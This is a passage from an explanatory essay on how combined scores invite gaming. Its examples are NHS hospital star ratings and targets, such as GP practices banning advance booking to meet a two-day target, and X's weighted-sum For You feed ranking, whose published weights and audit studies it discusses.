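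However, Wales was not a neutral comparison. Many people believed that failing hospitals there were more likely to be rewarded, since the usual response to poor performance was extra money. Suppose waits fell by 10% in England and rose by 10% in Wales, but would have stayed level in Wales without those rewards. The star ratings would then explain only half of the gap. With only one country on each side, we also can't tell how much the gap would have varied by chance.

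In *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?*, Bevan (2009) recalls that John Major's government introduced targets for hospital waits and ambulance response times in 1991, long before England had star ratings. He treats the star ratings as a test of such targets and concludes that they brought real improvements in care. His opponent in the debate, James Gubb, argued that the focus on targets ignored underlying problems that mattered to patients. Bevan was not a disinterested judge, since he had worked for the regulator and helped develop the ratings, but he also helped publicise the evidence of gaming.

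That evidence came partly from his colleagues at the regulator, whose work suggested that English hospitals and ambulance services had gamed the system to improve their ratings. If some English hospitals changed their records or the way they counted patients, the recorded fall in waits overstates the real one. Comparing England with Wales doesn't correct for this, because Welsh hospitals had less reason to do the same.

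The clearest example of a perverse result comes from a key target that required family doctors to offer every patient an appointment within two working days. According to *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, an article in the *BMJ*, many practices responded by refusing to book appointments more than two days ahead. In a survey, 30% of patients said their practice did not let them book three or more working days in advance.

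Banning advance booking helped practices meet the target. Suppose a practice has 100 appointments over the next two days, and 40 are already taken by patients who booked last week. If 80 people call today, it can see only 60 of them in time. If it had banned advance booking, it could see all 80. The target measured access for people who wanted to see a doctor soon, and practices met it by reducing access for people who wanted to plan ahead.

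Changing the gate to a sum or a product would not have prevented this, because advance booking had no score. The same article compares most indicators of healthcare performance to tin openers rather than dials, because they help people investigate performance rather than measure it directly. An unusual waiting time is therefore a reason to investigate a hospital, but a gate with jobs at stake treats the waiting time as a direct measure of performance.

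The multitask model predicts that staff under such pressure will shift effort away from unmeasured care. Shorter waits alone don't show whether this happened, because other care could have stayed the same, or even improved if hospitals reduced waits by organising their work more efficiently. To find out, researchers would need information about care that didn't count towards the rating.

### Social-media feeds

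Social networks apply combined scores under much stronger optimisation pressure, because their software selects a few dozen posts from thousands of candidates each time someone opens the app. X, formerly Twitter, uses a weighted sum for its main feed, called For You. X (2026) gives the formula as

final score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the reaction).

A machine-learning model predicts how likely a particular user is to like a post, reply to it, repost it, block its author and so on. Reactions that suggest interest have positive weights, and reactions such as blocking and reporting have negative ones.

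In August 2026, X also published the weights. Social Media Today, a news site for marketers, lists the following.

| Reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sharing by private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −43 |
| Muting the author | −59 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

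JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent analysis of X's code, explains that the weights multiply the predicted probabilities for one viewer, not the number of likes and reports a post has received. The claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which some people reached by dividing 234 by 0.5, is therefore wrong. The weights also compensate for how rare some reactions are. If a user has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts 0.023. A large weight therefore doesn't necessarily mean that X considers a reaction important.

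The sum can still favour posts that annoy people. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friendly post, a 0.5% chance of replying to it and a 0.1% chance of copying its link. The post's score is 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.02 = 0.095. A provocative post has only a 2% chance of a like but a 5% chance of a reply, and the same chance of a copied link. It scores 0.28, nearly three times as much, before any penalty. It will rank below the friendly post only if the predicted chance of a report exceeds about 1 in 1,270, and many people who are angry enough to reply never report anything.

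Multiplying the predictions would not clearly solve this. Reactions are partly redundant signs of interest. Someone who enjoys a post may copy its link without replying, and a product would penalise the post for its low chance of a reply. The more basic error is treating an angry reply as a sign that the user wants more of the same.

X does multiply scores after calculating the sum. According to JOPR, a post from an account the user doesn't follow has its score multiplied by 0.75. Successive posts by the same author have their scores multiplied by 1, 0.625, 0.4375 and so on, down to 0.25. Because these discounts would raise a negative score, X first compresses negative scores into a narrow band just above zero, keeping their order.

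Published weights show what a feed rewards but not whether users are better off. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's ranking with a feed that shows the newest posts first. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to select only the striking results. Twitter's ranking amplified emotionally charged posts and posts hostile to the other political side. Users said such posts made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer the political posts that the ranking selected.

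Milli and colleagues also explored ranking posts by what users say they want to see. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content but may have favoured posts that agreed with users' existing views. What people say they want is also a proxy, and optimising it may have its own drawbacks.

The audit compares whole ranking systems, so it can't show which weight was responsible. It also concerns an older system. In the code that Twitter published in March 2023, a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*. A reply had 27 times the weight of a like, compared with 10 times in August 2026. X has also since replaced the model that makes the predictions.

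Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a similar mismatch. Researchers surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared each person's answers with posts in their For You feed and their Following feed, which contains only accounts they have chosen. For You was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people engaging more with posts they disagree with. Part of the difference could also arise because For You includes strangers' posts, while people tend to follow accounts they agree with.

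Publishing the weights also shows authors what to aim for. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* raised this risk in its analysis of the earlier code. Soon after the August 2026 release, Social Media Today told readers that the best way to maximise reach on X was to optimise for re-sharing. Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reports that X withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, so that spammers could not use the code to evade them.

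X has also started to add conditions to the sum. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's unofficial account of a later release, describes labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description of the reply label, the predicted chance of a reply no longer adds to the score of a post with that label. This is more selective than lowering the weight on replies, which would also penalise real conversations. However, Mick could not confirm that the rule was active, because one of the switches that control it is not in the public code. The rule's success also depends on whether X's software can distinguish sincere questions from attempts to collect replies.

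### Evidence without a comparison group

When every country or post faces the same rule, researchers can still recalculate the scores under a different one. Rodríguez, for example, applied the old HDI formula to the 2010 data. Comparing the 2009 and 2010 rankings would have mixed the effect of the geometric mean with the effects of the new indicators and bounds that UNDP introduced at the same time. Recalculation isolates the formula's effect exactly, as long as nobody's behaviour depends on the formula.

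That condition is more doubtful for a feed. Milli and colleagues examined ranking by stated preferences using posts that people had already written under Twitter's own ranking. If X adopted the new ranking, people would learn what it rewards and write different posts, so the benefits might shrink or grow.

Gaming sometimes leaves traces that researchers can detect without a comparison. Suppose an ambulance service has to reach patients within 8 minutes and records 300 arrivals in the seventh minute, 600 in the eighth and 50 in the ninth. Traffic and distance would not explain such a jump just before the limit. Either crews hurry when they are about to miss the target or someone alters the times, and an auditor could determine which by checking the original call records. A smooth pattern would not prove that the service was honest, because staff might alter the times less obviously or neglect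 patients the target doesn't cover.

A documented case can also show that a measure allows a particular form of gaming, but not how common the gaming is or whether it outweighs the benefits. The survey of patients estimates how many faced limits on advance booking, but it can't show how many practices introduced those limits because of the target, since some may have had them already. A survey from before the target would help, and one from a similar area without the target would help more.

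Timing is weaker evidence when several things change at once. The weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in the release that Mick describes, with three intermediate values. The weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same period, so the penalty relative to a like fell from about 86 to 79. If users then reported seeing fewer unwanted posts, nobody outside X could tell whether the cause was the weights, the new labels or a change in what people were posting.
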